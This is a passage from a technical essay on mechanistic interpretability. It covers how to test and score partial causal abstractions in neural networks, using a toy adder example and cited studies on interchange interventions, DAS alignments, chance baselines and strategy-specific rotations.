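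Grant and colleagues also found divergence in practice with three methods, including a version of DAS applied to a 7-billion-parameter language model. In each case, the patched states were farther from the natural states than two samples of natural states were from each other. They point out that this doesn't invalidate the methods, because divergence can be harmless.

One of their harmless cases closely resembles a strategy variable. In it, two quantities inside a network vary together, but the later layers use only the sign of the second. In the adder, the value along the direction for S might be positive for all inputs that trigger B and grow with X. Copying the value for X = 8 into a run with X = 2 then produces a combination that never occurs naturally. But if the later layers depend only on whether the value is positive, they still run B, and the swap correctly shows what S does.

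Divergence can also give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive. They try to change class B inputs to class A by adding the average difference between the classes. This works on one of the two possible class B inputs by raising the sum to 0.5, but the whole 0.5 comes from the third unit, which is inactive on every natural input of either class. In a real network, such dormant pathways could produce the 11 in the joint test even if the network had no algorithm B.

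Even without such a pathway, the output of a mixed state needn't lie between the outputs of the two states it combines. *Represented but misread* (2026) copied internal states from a fine-tuned language model into its base version. In one case this lowered the base model's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model scored −0.04, so copying the states changed the score by more than the difference between the two models.

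An intervention that puts the network in an unnatural state can still show that a location can control which algorithm runs, as long as the control works reliably. To claim that the network uses that location to select an algorithm on ordinary inputs, the experimenter also needs evidence that the later layers are doing what they do when B runs normally.

### How to check a cross-strategy swap

The most obvious check is to measure how far the patched state lies from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, flags a state that is more than two units away, on a scale adjusted for how much natural states vary in each direction. It classifies a flagged state as pernicious if the patch has at least a tenth of the effect of the original difference. A successful swap of a strategy variable must combine values that never occur together and must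 have a clear effect in the joint test, so the library could classify as pernicious exactly the swaps that work.

Distance is also a poor guide to whether an intervention uses the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. The researchers then switched the pathways off to find which successful interventions had depended on them, and measured how well various scores identified these cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about choosing "he" or "she", and at most 0.62 on a grammar task. On the pronoun task, the misleading interventions therefore tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest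 that a hidden pathway can let a small, ordinary-looking change decide the answer, while a genuine success often requires a larger change.

Examining the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen limited each later neuron to its range in natural runs with the same output, then measured how much of the evidence for the answer disappeared. This measure scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway drove individual neurons out of their usual range. But in the three larger models, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. A cross-strategy swap is an example of this harder case, because P = 12 and S = B are both normal values on their own. Moving the whole activity pattern towards similar natural patterns before limiting the neurons raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in some cases, but one model remained at 0.48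 on the pronoun task.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions with standard methods relied heavily on neurons whose activations were outside their usual range. This suggests that the crudest errors are rare, but in the models with added pathways the same test detected at most 2.6 per cent of the cases with unusual combinations of activations. For the adder, the comparison would also have to be specific to the strategy, so that after a swap that sets S to B, the later layers are compared with those in natural runs of B rather than those in all runs that output the same number.

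One can train the alignment to produce fewer unnatural states instead of checking states afterwards. Grant and colleagues add a term to the training loss that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the same high-level values. No natural state has P = 12 and S = B, so that combination has no average. A modified version compares the subspace of one variable at a time, so for S it should need only natural inputs that trigger B. In a synthetic test, training with this version reduced the distance between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA remained above 0.99. Grant and colleagues warn that hidden pathways can remain even when distances are smaller.

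A simpler control measures how much disruption the crossing itself causes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) copied states between two versions of a model and used transfers from the same input to measure this disruption. In the adder, one input can't trigger both algorithms, but a source whose partial sums match P can serve a similar purpose. The source (4, 3, 4) triggers B, and its X + Y and Y + Z are both 7, the same as P on the base (2, 5, 4). If the place for P holds either partial sum and the base still uses A, the output should stay at 11. If the intervention also transfers the choice of B, the output should be 2 + 7 = 9. Most other outputs would suggest that the intervention damaged the computation.

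The experimenter can also choose sources close to the boundary between the algorithms. An input with X = 4 triggers B but otherwise differs little from one with X = 3, so swapping S between them should create a smaller conflict than swapping it between X = 8 and X = 2.

### Experiments that patch between regimes

*Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) tested language models on a rule with two branches, such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". In the base input, the number is above 5, so the answer is "dog". One source input swaps "dog" and "cat" in the rule and uses a number that isn't above 5, so its answer is also "dog". If the state copied from the source holds the answer, the output shouldn't change. If it holds the result of the test, that the condition is false, the base's rule should change the output to "cat".

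In layers 20 to 22 of Gemma-3-4B, copying the last token's state from this source changed the answer to "cat" in 97 to 100 per cent of cases. From layer 23 on, it had no such effect. A source with the reversed rule and a number above 5 has a true condition, but its answer is "cat". Copying its state changed the answer in none of the cases up to layer 22 and in 99 per cent of them from layer 23 on. The model seems to represent the condition first and the answer later. The same separation appeared in 17 of 18 combinations of three models and six languages, by a criterion fixed in advance.

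This comes close to the joint test for S. Source and base give the same answer on their own, and the hidden difference between them shows only when the state is copied into a run with a different rule. Thavarasa and Sukumar also compared the direction they found for the condition with a random direction of equal size. Their direction produced 67 per cent of the full effect and the random one 3 per cent, so disruption alone doesn't explain the result. But the prompt supplies the rule and, as in the experiment by Minder and colleagues, the two options lead to different answers, so this isn't a choice between two algorithms for the same function.

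The same study shows how a candidate for a strategy variable could fail. The researchers used a form of DAS to look for a subspace that directs the model to one answer or the other. The subspace reached an IIA of 1.00 for "dog" and "cat" on new examples in all three models, but with "fox" and "owl" it changed the answer in at most 1.3 per cent of cases. In Gemma-3-4B it still worked for "dog" and "cat" when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese, so it was tied to those two words rather than to a general choice between branches. Anyone who finds a location for S should likewise test it with partial sums and answers absent from the training data.

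*RomanLens* (2025) illustrates a similar separation with translation prompts. The source prompt translates "elephant", and the base prompt translates "sun" from French into Hindi. If the patched model produces the Hindi word for "elephant", the patch has transferred the concept but not the output language. Similarly, an output of 14 in the adder would show that the patch has transferred the partial sum but not the choice of algorithm.

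A model should reach the same answer to a maths problem whether it writes out its steps or answers directly. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, gave models school maths problems with instructions to do one or the other. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6 per cent when it wrote out its steps, but only 8.7 per cent when it had to answer directly. The researchers then copied the internal state at one token of the written solution into the last position of the direct prompt for the same problem. For 99.5 per cent of the problems, at least one such copy led to the right answer.

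That figure comes from trying every token of the solution at about half of the layers. On average, a copy succeeded in 18 to 33 per cent of cases, depending on the layer. When the researchers replaced the states behind successful copies with random vectors of the same size, the model still gave the right answer in 20.7 per cent of cases. Disruption may therefore explain part of the effect, perhaps by stopping the model from answering directly, although the model already solved some of the problems with the direct prompt.

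The text Llama wrote after a state was copied in also showed whether it worked through the problem or answered directly. States from the first quarter of a written solution made it write out a full solution in 21.9 per cent of cases, compared with 9.8 per cent for states from the last quarter. Across states from all parts of the solution, Llama was right 62.5 per cent of the time when the copied state triggered full reasoning and 10.8 per cent of the time when it produced only a final answer. A single copied state can therefore sometimes change how the model works on a problem as well as what information it has. Because answering directly usually fails, a switch between the two methods can change accuracy, whereas changing S alone in the adder wouldn't.

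## How to score a partial abstraction

The first step in scoring a partial abstraction is to separate swaps within a cell from swaps between cells, because a single IIA over all pairs of inputs mixes the two. Swaps within a cell test whether the hypothesis holds there, while swaps between cells test whether it also holds across the boundary.

### What the average combines

Let $w_j$ be the share of inputs in cell $j$, and $a_{jk}$ the accuracy of swaps with the base in cell $j$ and the source in cell $k$. If the test uses every pair, then

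$$\mathrm{IIA} \;=\; \sum_j w_j^2\,a_{jj} \;+\; \sum_{j\neq k} w_j w_k\,a_{jk}$$

The first sum covers swaps within cells, and the second covers swaps between them. Suppose there are two equally large cells, and every swap within a cell succeeds but only one in five swaps between the cells does. Half of all pairs fall within a cell, so the IIA is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. A hypothesis that fails on a random 40 per cent of pairs also scores 0.6, but its accuracy is about 0.6 both within and between cells, however the inputs are divided, as long as the rule for dividing them is chosen in advance.

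The adder that switches algorithms at X = 5 is a fuller example. We assume that it stores both partial sums in the same place and that the base determines which algorithm its later layers use. The table gives the accuracy of "X + Y first" for each combination.

| | Source with X at most 5 | Source with X above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base with X at most 5 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Base with X above 5 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

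The overall IIA, which is the average of the four values, is 0.32. A reader who saw only that number would probably reject the hypothesis, although it is exactly right for half the inputs.

Small cells have even less influence on the average, because a cell's weight is the square of its share of the inputs. A cell with 30 per cent supplies only 9 per cent of the pairs. With ten equal cells, perfect accuracy within all of them adds just 0.1 to the IIA.

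### Strength, density and membership

Strength measures how many inputs a hypothesis covers, so it means little without the hypothesis's accuracy. Pîslar and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect accuracy but a strength of 0, while assigning every input to one detailed algorithm gives a strength of 1 but usually lower accuracy. They therefore compare strengths at a fixed IIA, λ.

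A lower λ also admits inputs that the hypothesis doesn't fit. Suppose it is right for $m$ inputs, and the experimenter adds others until the set has $n$ members. If a share $q$ of the swaps involving an added input succeed by coincidence, the set's IIA is approximately

$$\frac{m^2 + q\,(n^2-m^2)}{n^2}, \qquad\text{which stays at or above } \lambda \text{ while}\qquad \frac{n}{m} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{\lambda-q}}$$

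With a λ of 0.8 and a $q$ of 0.1, the set can grow by 13 per cent. In a task with two equally common answers, $q$ may be around 0.5, and the set can then grow by 29 per cent at a λ of 0.8 but only 5 per cent at a λ of 0.95. A rise in strength between these two levels of λ may therefore reflect padding, so it helps to report strength at several levels.

Strength also doesn't measure how much the hypothesis claims. In the early layers of the GPT-2 adder, a model in which P holds X alone covers every input, but it implies only that the network has not yet added X to anything. A high score on a variable close to the output also shows little, because almost any description of the network passes there. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested a published algorithm for GPT-2 on a version of the network trained further to concentrate the algorithm in fewer components, a comparison version, and the original.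 IIA for the output variable was nearly the same in all three (0.995, 0.985 and 0.995), but IIA for an intermediate variable differed widely (0.930, 0.735 and 0.645).

The score also depends on which inputs are counted. The bucketing method leaves out inputs that the network answers incorrectly, but a hypothesis can hold on some of these. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) tested an algorithm that checks a left and a right boundary on 1,000 inputs that the language model Alpaca answered incorrectly. The best IIA was 0.71, compared with 0.88 on inputs that Alpaca answered correctly. The pattern of scores across layers and positions was similar to that in the main experiment (correlation 0.84). The paper suggests that Alpaca may use the same mechanism on both sets and narrowly miss the right answer on one. A report should therefore state whether it measures strength as a share of all inputs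 or only of those answered correctly.

The density of a set's interchangeability graph lies between 2 × IIA − 1 and the IIA over the same pairs, so an IIA of 0.6 is compatible with any density from 0.2 to 0.6. In the earlier example with two equal cells, the density is at least 0.5. If 40 per cent of swaps failed independently instead, the density would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Density can therefore distinguish the two cases before anyone has found the cells. Within a cell, however, density adds little information beyond IIA, since a density of 0.98 implies an IIA between 0.98 and 0.99.

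We can test whether the boundary between cells follows a pattern by training a classifier to predict which cell an unseen input belongs to. Its accuracy needs to be compared with that of always guessing the largest cell. In the experiment on cities and languages, *Bucketing the Good Apples* reports an accuracy of 90 per cent. About 10 per cent of pairs had an edge, so the squared shares of the English and Spanish cells add up to at most about 0.10. Cities with other languages therefore make up at least 55 per cent of the total, and always guessing "other" would be right at least that often. The classifier did much better than this, but its accuracy doesn't show that the hypothesis is right inside any cell.

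### Average and worst-case error

The theory of approximate abstraction offers more ways to summarise failures. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) run an intervention on the detailed model, translate the result into a state of the high-level model, and measure its distance from the state the high-level model predicts. In their strictest measure, the error of an abstraction is the largest such distance over all allowed interventions and inputs. If the error is at most α, every prediction is within α of the detailed model's translated result.

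For models with a probability distribution over inputs, they define two milder measures. The first computes the expected distance over inputs for each intervention and takes the largest. The second replaces the expected distance with the probability that the distance is at least β, which suits cases where small errors are harmless. They leave the choice of distance to the researcher, since researchers care about different variables.

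In the switching adder, a natural distance is the difference between two totals. Let δ be 0 for an input with X at most 5, and Z − X for any other input. When the experimenter copies the partial sum from source to base, the network's output differs from the prediction of "X + Y first" by δ of the source minus δ of the base. Over all million pairs, the absolute difference averages 2.6, reaches at most 13, and is 5 or more on 24 per cent of pairs. The same hypothesis has an IIA of 0.32.

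IIA treats all wrong outputs as equally wrong. With that distance, the worst case over a subset is 0 if every swap in it succeeds and 1 if any swap fails, which is equivalent to the clique criterion. Averaging over bases and then taking the worst source is less sensitive to a single failure. Suppose 1 per cent of a cell's members fail in swaps with every other member. The cell's IIA is still about 0.98, but its worst source has an accuracy close to 0, which reveals those members. If instead 1 per cent of swaps fail at random in a cell of 500, even the worst source should succeed about 97 per cent of the time.

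Many sources can set P to the same value, and the network may treat them differently. Beckers and colleagues compare this to heating a room to a given temperature, which one could in theory do by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. They therefore add a distribution over the detailed interventions that implement each high-level one, average over it, and take the result for the worst high-level intervention. For an interchange intervention, this means calculating accuracy separately for each value of P. In the switching adder, accuracy is 0.55 for partial sums up to 6, which come only from inputs with X at most 5, and 0.09 for a partial sum of 20. This breakdown suggests where to look for the boundary before anyone builds a graph.

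Geiger and colleagues generalise these measures with three choices: a function that compares two outcomes, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the results. IIA uses exact agreement as the comparison and the mean as the statistic. There is no default distribution, so any average describes the swaps the experimenter chose to run.

Causal scrubbing, a related method from 2022, makes only replacements that leave every value in the high-level model unchanged, then checks whether the network's output also stays the same. For the base input (4, 2, 8), one could copy in the value at the place aligned with P from (1, 5, 3), because X + Y is 6 in both. If the place holds X + Y, the network still outputs 14. If it holds Y + Z, the output is 4 + (5 + 3) = 12, and if it holds the complete sum, the output is 9. The swap reveals any extra information at that place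 that affects the output.

This swap alone can't detect a place that has no effect, so the full method also replaces the rest of the network's state. It takes the state for Z from another input in which Z is 8, and everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant from arbitrary inputs. If the place aligned with P had no effect, the network would have to get X and Y from parts that now come from those other inputs, and would usually give the wrong total.

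Causal scrubbing also has weaknesses. A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters at every step allows no replacements, so it always passes, much like the trivial model. The method also compares average performance before and after the replacements, so an output that is too high on one input can cancel one that is too low on another. To test a partial abstraction with causal scrubbing, the experimenter would draw replacements from inputs in the same cell.

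### Swaps that predict no change

Some cells match a hypothesis only because no swap within them should change anything, as with the English-speaking cities. One of the logic task's two cells has the same problem. "A and B" is true there, so (A and B) or C is true whatever C is. The hypothesis that the tested direction holds the final answer therefore predicts "true" for every swap in that cell.

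The remedy is to count only informative pairs, those where the swap should change the output:

$$H_{P\leftarrow s}(b) \;\neq\; H(b)$$

Intervening at a place with no effect leaves the output unchanged. Such a place therefore scores exactly 0 on pairs whose predicted output differs from the original one, provided that the network answers the base input correctly. The 2021 rule of Geiger and colleagues requires only one such pair per clique. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) chooses all its pairs this way.

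In the logic task, scoring only the informative pairs widens the gap between the C direction and a place with no effect from 0.28 to 0.70. This assumes, as the earlier calculation did, that the direction holds only C. Its expected IIA is then 0.81 over all pairs and 0.70 over the informative ones, which make up 47 per cent of the total. A place with no effect would score 0.53 over all pairs and 0 on the informative ones.

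In the cell where "A and B" is false, half of the pairs are informative, and all of those should succeed. The other cell has no informative pairs. Under this rule, the hypothesis can get credit for at most the first cell, which contains 75 per cent of the inputs, even though both cells have a density close to 1.

The share of pairs the rule discards depends on the task. In the addition task, 93 per cent of pairs are informative for "X + Y first", so the rule discards very few. Estimating an accuracy near 0.9 to within two percentage points takes about 860 independent informative pairs. If a variable changes the answer on only 5 per cent of pairs, the experimenter needs about 17,000 candidate pairs to find that many. She can save computation by calculating the high-level model's predictions first and skipping the uninformative swaps, but she still needs informative pairs, and a small cell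 may not contain them.

The pairs must also involve enough different inputs. If 49 of the 50 inputs in a cell share an answer and one has a different answer, the cell may have 98 informative pairs, but they all include that one input, so they are closer to one observation than to 98. Similarly, a clique of 383 examples could satisfy the rule from 2021 with only one unusual member.

Uninformative pairs are still useful as a separate test because they can show whether a place in the network carries extra information. In the example from causal scrubbing, the right prediction was that nothing would change, and a place with the complete sum would have failed. Informative pairs test whether the place controls the output as the hypothesis claims. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of pairs keeps many easy successes on uninformative pairs from hiding failures on informative ones.

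Accuracy on informative pairs also has a ceiling that depends on the network. Copying the whole internal state from the source is a natural reference point, since a subspace is only part of that state. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), DAS had a median accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00 at the models' readout, depending on the model, while copying the whole state reached 0.93 to 0.97. In 555 of the 1,103 cases the paper examined where the effect of DAS exceeded its reference level, DAS was also significantly more accurate than copying the whole state, so some of its success may come from training the subspace. In another 317, both methods got every pair right, so accuracy couldn't distinguish them.

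### How large a subset could arise by chance?

Even a useless hypothesis succeeds on some pairs, and a search through many inputs will find some set where those successes happen to coincide. The size of a cell therefore needs a chance level. The entity-binding graph had 512 inputs, and 24 per cent of pairs had an edge. If each edge were an independent draw with that probability, the expected number of cliques with $k$ members would be

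$$\binom{512}{k}\,0.24^{\,k(k-1)/2}$$

A random graph of this size and density would contain on average about 170 cliques with seven members, 0.49 with eight and 0.0003 with nine. The largest clique would usually have seven or eight members, and one with nine would appear in about one graph in 3,000. The largest chance clique grows very slowly with the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and the same density, it would have about eleven members.

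The bucketing method accepts a density of 0.98 instead of a perfect clique, but a set of ten or fewer inputs must still be a perfect clique. Ten inputs have 45 pairs, so one missing edge lowers the density to 0.978. A cell in this graph can have at most 253 members, because a larger one would need more edges than the whole graph contains. Readers can compare a cell's size with these two limits.

By this standard, almost any cell of a few dozen inputs would be strong evidence. But real edges aren't independent, because whether a swap succeeds depends on properties that many inputs share. For example, suppose a task has four equally common answers, and the hypothesis is that a certain place holds the answer when that place actually has no effect on the output. A swap then succeeds exactly when base and source have the same answer. With 512 inputs, the 128 that share each answer form a perfect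 clique. The graph's density is about 0.25, almost the same as in the entity-binding experiment, but its largest clique is more than ten times the size that independent edges would allow.

Inputs also differ in how easily a swap changes the network's output. If the network is very confident about an answer, replacing part of its state may rarely change that answer. Such an input will have an edge with every partner for which the hypothesis predicts no change in either direction. A search that starts with the best-connected inputs, as the bucketing method does, will tend to collect these high-confidence inputs.

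A better comparison keeps these dependencies and removes only the hypothesized relation. One way is to repeat the whole analysis on a random subspace of the same size, with the same inputs and the same search. *Circuit Condensation* includes a similar control that aligns the algorithm's variables with attention heads that have no known role in the task. The drawback is the extra computation, because each random subspace requires a full new set of swaps.

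The other way needs no new swaps. The experimenter groups the recorded swaps by base answer, source answer and predicted answer, then shuffles successes and failures within each group, keeping each input's total number of successes as close as possible to the original. She then finds the largest cell in the shuffled graph. If the real cell is larger than the largest cell in every one of 999 shuffled graphs, the probability of such a result under this shuffling is about 1 in 1,000. At the place with no effect, every swap in a group has the same result, so shuffling changes nothing. The real cliques of 128 no longer look surprising, because the shuffled graphs contain them too.

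*Bucketing the Good Apples* doesn't report how large its cells would be by chance. Its test on unseen inputs can't substitute for that baseline, because even a location with no effect can produce cells with a clear boundary.

### A score sheet for one hypothesis

The table below scores "X + Y first" in three situations, each with 1,000 inputs. In the first, the network is the adder that switches at X = 5. In the second, the tested place has no effect on the output. In the third, swaps fail at random, at a rate that gives the same overall IIA as the first. In each case, the cell is the largest clique, and cross-cell accuracy covers swaps between that cell and the remaining inputs.

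| | Switching adder | Place with no effect | Random failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIA over all pairs | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Strength | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| Accuracy on informative pairs in the cell | 1.00 | No such pairs | 1.00 |
| Cross-cell accuracy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Membership accuracy on unseen inputs | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Membership accuracy from guessing the larger group | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
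| Cells needed to cover every input at an IIA of 1 | 14 | 19 | At least 167 |

For the switching adder, the cell is the clique of 550 inputs described earlier. A swap succeeds only when base and source have the same δ, so every swap between this cell and the other inputs fails. The rule "X is at most 5" predicts membership in the cell correctly for 950 of the 1,000 inputs. It misses only the 50 inputs where X is above 5 and equals Z. Every input that the rule selects is in the cell, so the hypothesis also passes on all of those inputs.

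The place with no effect scores best on membership because its cell is defined exactly, as the 100 inputs where X + Y is 11. Its density is also 1. The lack of informative pairs is the only reason to reject it. Without them the cell shouldn't count, and the hypothesis's strength falls from 0.10 to 0.

With random failures, accuracy in the cell is perfect because the search picked about six inputs that happened to work together. No rule predicts which inputs these are, so the classifier does no better than guessing. On a fresh set of informative pairs, accuracy would return to 0.32.

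The last row shows that, with unlimited cells, the hypothesis covers every input in all three situations, so strength should be reported with the number of cells. Covering every input of the switching adder takes 14 cells with "X + Y first" alone, but only two if "Y + Z first" is available for the inputs that the first cell does not cover.

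## Searching for alignments that depend on the strategy

All these scores take the alignment as given. *Bucketing the Good Apples*, for example, defines the interchangeability graph for one fixed alignment, so a different subspace can produce different cells. If a network stores a variable in one subspace under one algorithm and in another under a second, a single DAS rotation trained on all inputs may fit neither.

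### What one rotation learns from two algorithms

Suppose an adder computes X + Y first when the numbers in the prompt are digits, and Y + Z first when they are words. At the tested layer, the partial sum lies along a direction $u_A$ for digits and $u_B$ for words, and in each case the later layers read it along that direction. The angle between the two directions is θ. An experimenter uses DAS to find a single direction $r$ for the partial sum, training only on pairs in which both prompts use the same number format.

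Take two digit prompts whose partial sums differ by $d$, and let α be the angle between $r$ and $u_A$. A swap along $r$ should change the partial sum by $d$, but the later layers read a change of only

$$u_A^{\top} r\, r^{\top} u_A\, d \;=\; d\cos^2\alpha$$

If $r$ is 45° away from $u_A$, the swap carries over half of the difference. The error in the total is $d\sin^2\alpha$. DAS minimises cross-entropy, which grows roughly with the square of this error if the network's score for an answer falls with the square of its distance from the internal total. For two equally large groups, the loss is then proportional to

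$$\sin^4\alpha + \sin^4(\theta-\alpha)$$

This is smallest when $r$ lies halfway between $u_A$ and $u_B$. The table gives the resulting accuracy for numbers from 1 to 10, assuming the network rounds to the nearest whole number and ties count as failures.

| Angle between the two directions | Share of the difference carried over by the halfway direction | Its accuracy in each group | Average accuracy of a direction that fits one group exactly |
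|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 60° | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

At 90°, training selects the halfway direction, which almost always fails, over one that works perfectly for half the inputs, because many moderate errors add up to a lower loss than fewer large ones. Dividing the inputs afterwards won't reveal a group that the halfway direction fits. If one group has 70 per cent of the inputs, the direction with the lowest loss moves towards that group's, but its accuracy on that group is still only 0.44.

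The result depends on the loss. If the penalty for a wrong answer levels off, DAS may find $u_A$ or $u_B$ instead, and dividing the inputs afterward can show which group the solution fits.

A larger subspace can avoid the compromise, but it can also hide the difference between the groups. With two dimensions, DAS can include both $u_A$ and $u_B$, and every swap within a group may succeed even though the network stores the partial sum in a different direction for each group. But if $u_B$ holds Z in digit prompts and $u_A$ holds X in spelled-out ones, swapping both directions copies everything that determines the answer from the source. On the earlier pair (4, 2, 8) and (3, 9, 7), the network then outputs the source's total of 19 instead of the predicted 20.

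### Training a rotation for each algorithm

In their addition and logic experiments, Pîslar and colleagues trained one rotation per candidate model on pairs drawn from all the inputs, and only then assigned the inputs to models. For addition, DAS could use the activations at all six tokens of the prompt, or 6 × 768 = 4,608 numbers per layer. Subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions gave similar results.

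The weakness is the choice of training pairs. In the adder that switches at X = 5, only a quarter of all pairs have both inputs in the first cell. On most of the other pairs, "X + Y first" predicts an output that the network doesn't produce, so training on them can move the rotation away from the subspace that works within the cell. A cell might therefore be small because the rotation is poor, rather than because the hypothesis holds on few inputs.

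If the experimenter can sort the inputs into groups in advance, she can avoid this by training one rotation per group. She fixes the sorting rule before running any swaps, draws base and source from the same group, and computes the targets with that group's algorithm. She then tests each rotation on new inputs from its own group. For the adder above, she would sort prompts by whether they contain digits or words.

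Trinley and colleagues did something similar in their pronoun study. They built three datasets of 14,400 examples, each designed to isolate one mechanism (binding, recency or stereotype), and trained a rotation for every mechanism on every dataset. The nine rotations per language model had IIAs from 0.25 to 1.00. The results show that separate training is practical. But the datasets differ in which mechanisms favour the same pronoun, not in which mechanism the model uses, so they don't test whether the model switches between mechanisms.

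Without labels, one could alternate between training and assignment. The aim is to choose cells $\Delta_j$ and rotations $R_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_j |\Delta_j|\;\overline{\mathcal{L}}_j(R_j,\Delta_j)$$

where $\overline{\mathcal{L}}_j$ is the average DAS loss over pairs in cell $j$, with targets from algorithm $j$. The steps would be:

1. Divide the inputs at random between the algorithms.
2. Train each rotation on pairs from its own cell.
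3. Move an input to another cell if this lowers the total loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no input moves.
5. Start again from several other random divisions, and test the best result on new inputs.

This procedure follows from the definitions of the DAS loss and the cells. It resembles k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning points to centres and moving the centres. Pîslar and colleagues stop after the first assignment and don't retrain.

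The loss has to be an average within each cell. A plain sum over pairs would favor even divisions, because two halves together contain only half as many pairs as the whole set. The search must also exclude the trivial model, or it would assign every input to that model. The experimenter should train only on informative pairs.

The search can also get stuck. After a random division, both cells contain nearly the same mixture of inputs, so the two rotations for the partial sum may end up near the halfway direction. Each input then fits both rotations about equally well, and only small imbalances between the starting cells can separate the rotations. Step 5 therefore uses random restarts.

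### Letting a second network choose the subspace

The place to intervene can also vary from input to input. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, allows an alignment to include a rule for choosing the place. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the rule can select the token of the correct option, whose position depends on the length of the question.

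Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, train a second network to make this choice. They tested it on Llama 3 8B with questions about cities, Nobel laureates and three other kinds of entity. The second network works at one fixed layer of Llama, in these steps:

1. It reads a description of the variable, such as "the country a city is in", together with Llama's internal states on the base and the source.
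2. It scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, and the option of leaving each base token unchanged.
3. It produces a vector $v$ that adjusts a shared subspace $R_0$ of 128 dimensions.
4. For the pairs of tokens with the highest scores, the adjusted subspace takes its value from the source.

The adjustment is a reflection:

$$R_v \;=\; \Big(I - \frac{2\,v v^{\top}}{v^{\top} v}\Big) R_0$$

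It keeps the columns orthonormal, as DAS requires. Training adjusts the second network and leaves Llama unchanged.

The score in these tests is the average of two percentages: how often a swap changes the attribute it should change, and how often it leaves other attributes alone. A subspace with no effect would score 50. HyperDAS scored 84.7 and multi-task DAS at a fixed token scored 76.0, but HyperDAS used about 2.4 times as much computation in training. These results come from a separate HyperDAS for each of the five kinds of entity. Using a single one for all five lowered the average score to about 81, although the score for occupations rose.

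The reflection in the formula changes at most one direction of $R_0$, so the subspaces for any two inputs share at least 126 of their 128 dimensions. HyperDAS can choose different tokens for two strategies, but it can't give them entirely separate subspaces at the same token. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors $v$ cluster by attribute, with latitude and longitude close together, and they infer that HyperDAS learns a different subspace for each attribute. By this calculation, those subspaces differ in at most two directions, although that can be enough to separate attributes.

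A second network could also solve the task without finding the variable. If its input includes the attribute queried in the base prompt, it can learn to intervene only when that attribute matches the description. Sun and colleagues prevent this by hiding the relevant part of the base prompt. In a search for strategies, the second network could learn to predict from the numbers which algorithm the experimenter expects, and select a different place for each even if the adder never switches. One check would be to fix the places it selects in each group and train ordinary DAS there. Another would be to run the same search on an adder known to use one algorithm.

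HyperDAS also tended to read an attribute from one token of the source and write it to a different token of the base. When Sun and colleagues required it to treat base and source alike, the average score fell to 76.9, little better than the baseline. Most of the drop came from verbs, and the score for cities rose slightly. They tested attributes of entities, not algorithms, so we don't yet know whether the method can find strategies.

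### Do two learned alignments really differ?

Two runs of DAS rarely produce the same matrix, so a difference between $R_1$ and $R_2$ is weak evidence that the two groups use different variables. A transfer test instead compares the effects of the rotations. The experimenter freezes the rotation trained on one group and measures its IIA on new pairs from the other group, then does the reverse. If each rotation scores as high on the other group as the rotation trained on that group, the two groups probably share one variable.

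*Interpretability at Scale* used this test on Alpaca, which had to judge whether a price fell within a given range. The researchers trained a rotation for the variable "above the lower limit" with a range of 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, then froze the rotation and changed the range to 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second, so Alpaca seems to represent the comparison the same way for both.

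For the adder, the rotation for digit prompts can be tested on spelled-out prompts with either Y + Z or X + Y as the variable. If it passes with Y + Z, both algorithms store their partial sums in the same subspace, and one alignment is enough. If it passes with X + Y, the network also computes X + Y on spelled-out prompts.

A high transfer score can also come from a subspace large enough to contain two separate variables. Repeating the test with fewer dimensions can reveal this, because a subspace just large enough for one group's variable should fail on the other group. A low score is evidence of a difference only if each rotation works well on its own group. A useful control is to split one group at random and train a rotation on each half. If these rotations transfer badly between the halves, the problem is in the training rather than a difference in strategy.

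Trinley and colleagues tested each of their three pronoun rotations on datasets built to isolate recency, stereotype and binding. In Gemma-2-9B, where all three rotations came from layer 10, the recency rotation scored 0.99 on its own dataset and 0.12 and 0.00 on the other two. The stereotype rotation scored 0.70 on both its own dataset and the binding dataset, where the binding rotation scored only 0.51. The binding rotation wasn't the best on its own dataset in any of the six models. Training rotations separately and giving them different labels therefore doesn't guarantee that they find different variables.

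In four of the six models, the rotations came from different layers, so a low score could reflect a difference in depth as well as in subspace. Trinley and colleagues take the different layers as a first sign that the mechanisms are separate. However, they list the best layers for OLMo-2-7B as 14, 14 and 16 in one place and as 8, 6 and 0 in another.

Within a layer, one can compare the subspaces directly by their principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions at right angles to the pair already chosen, and so on. They follow from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of a small matrix:

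$$\cos\theta_i \;=\; \sigma_i\big(R_1^{\top}R_2\big)$$

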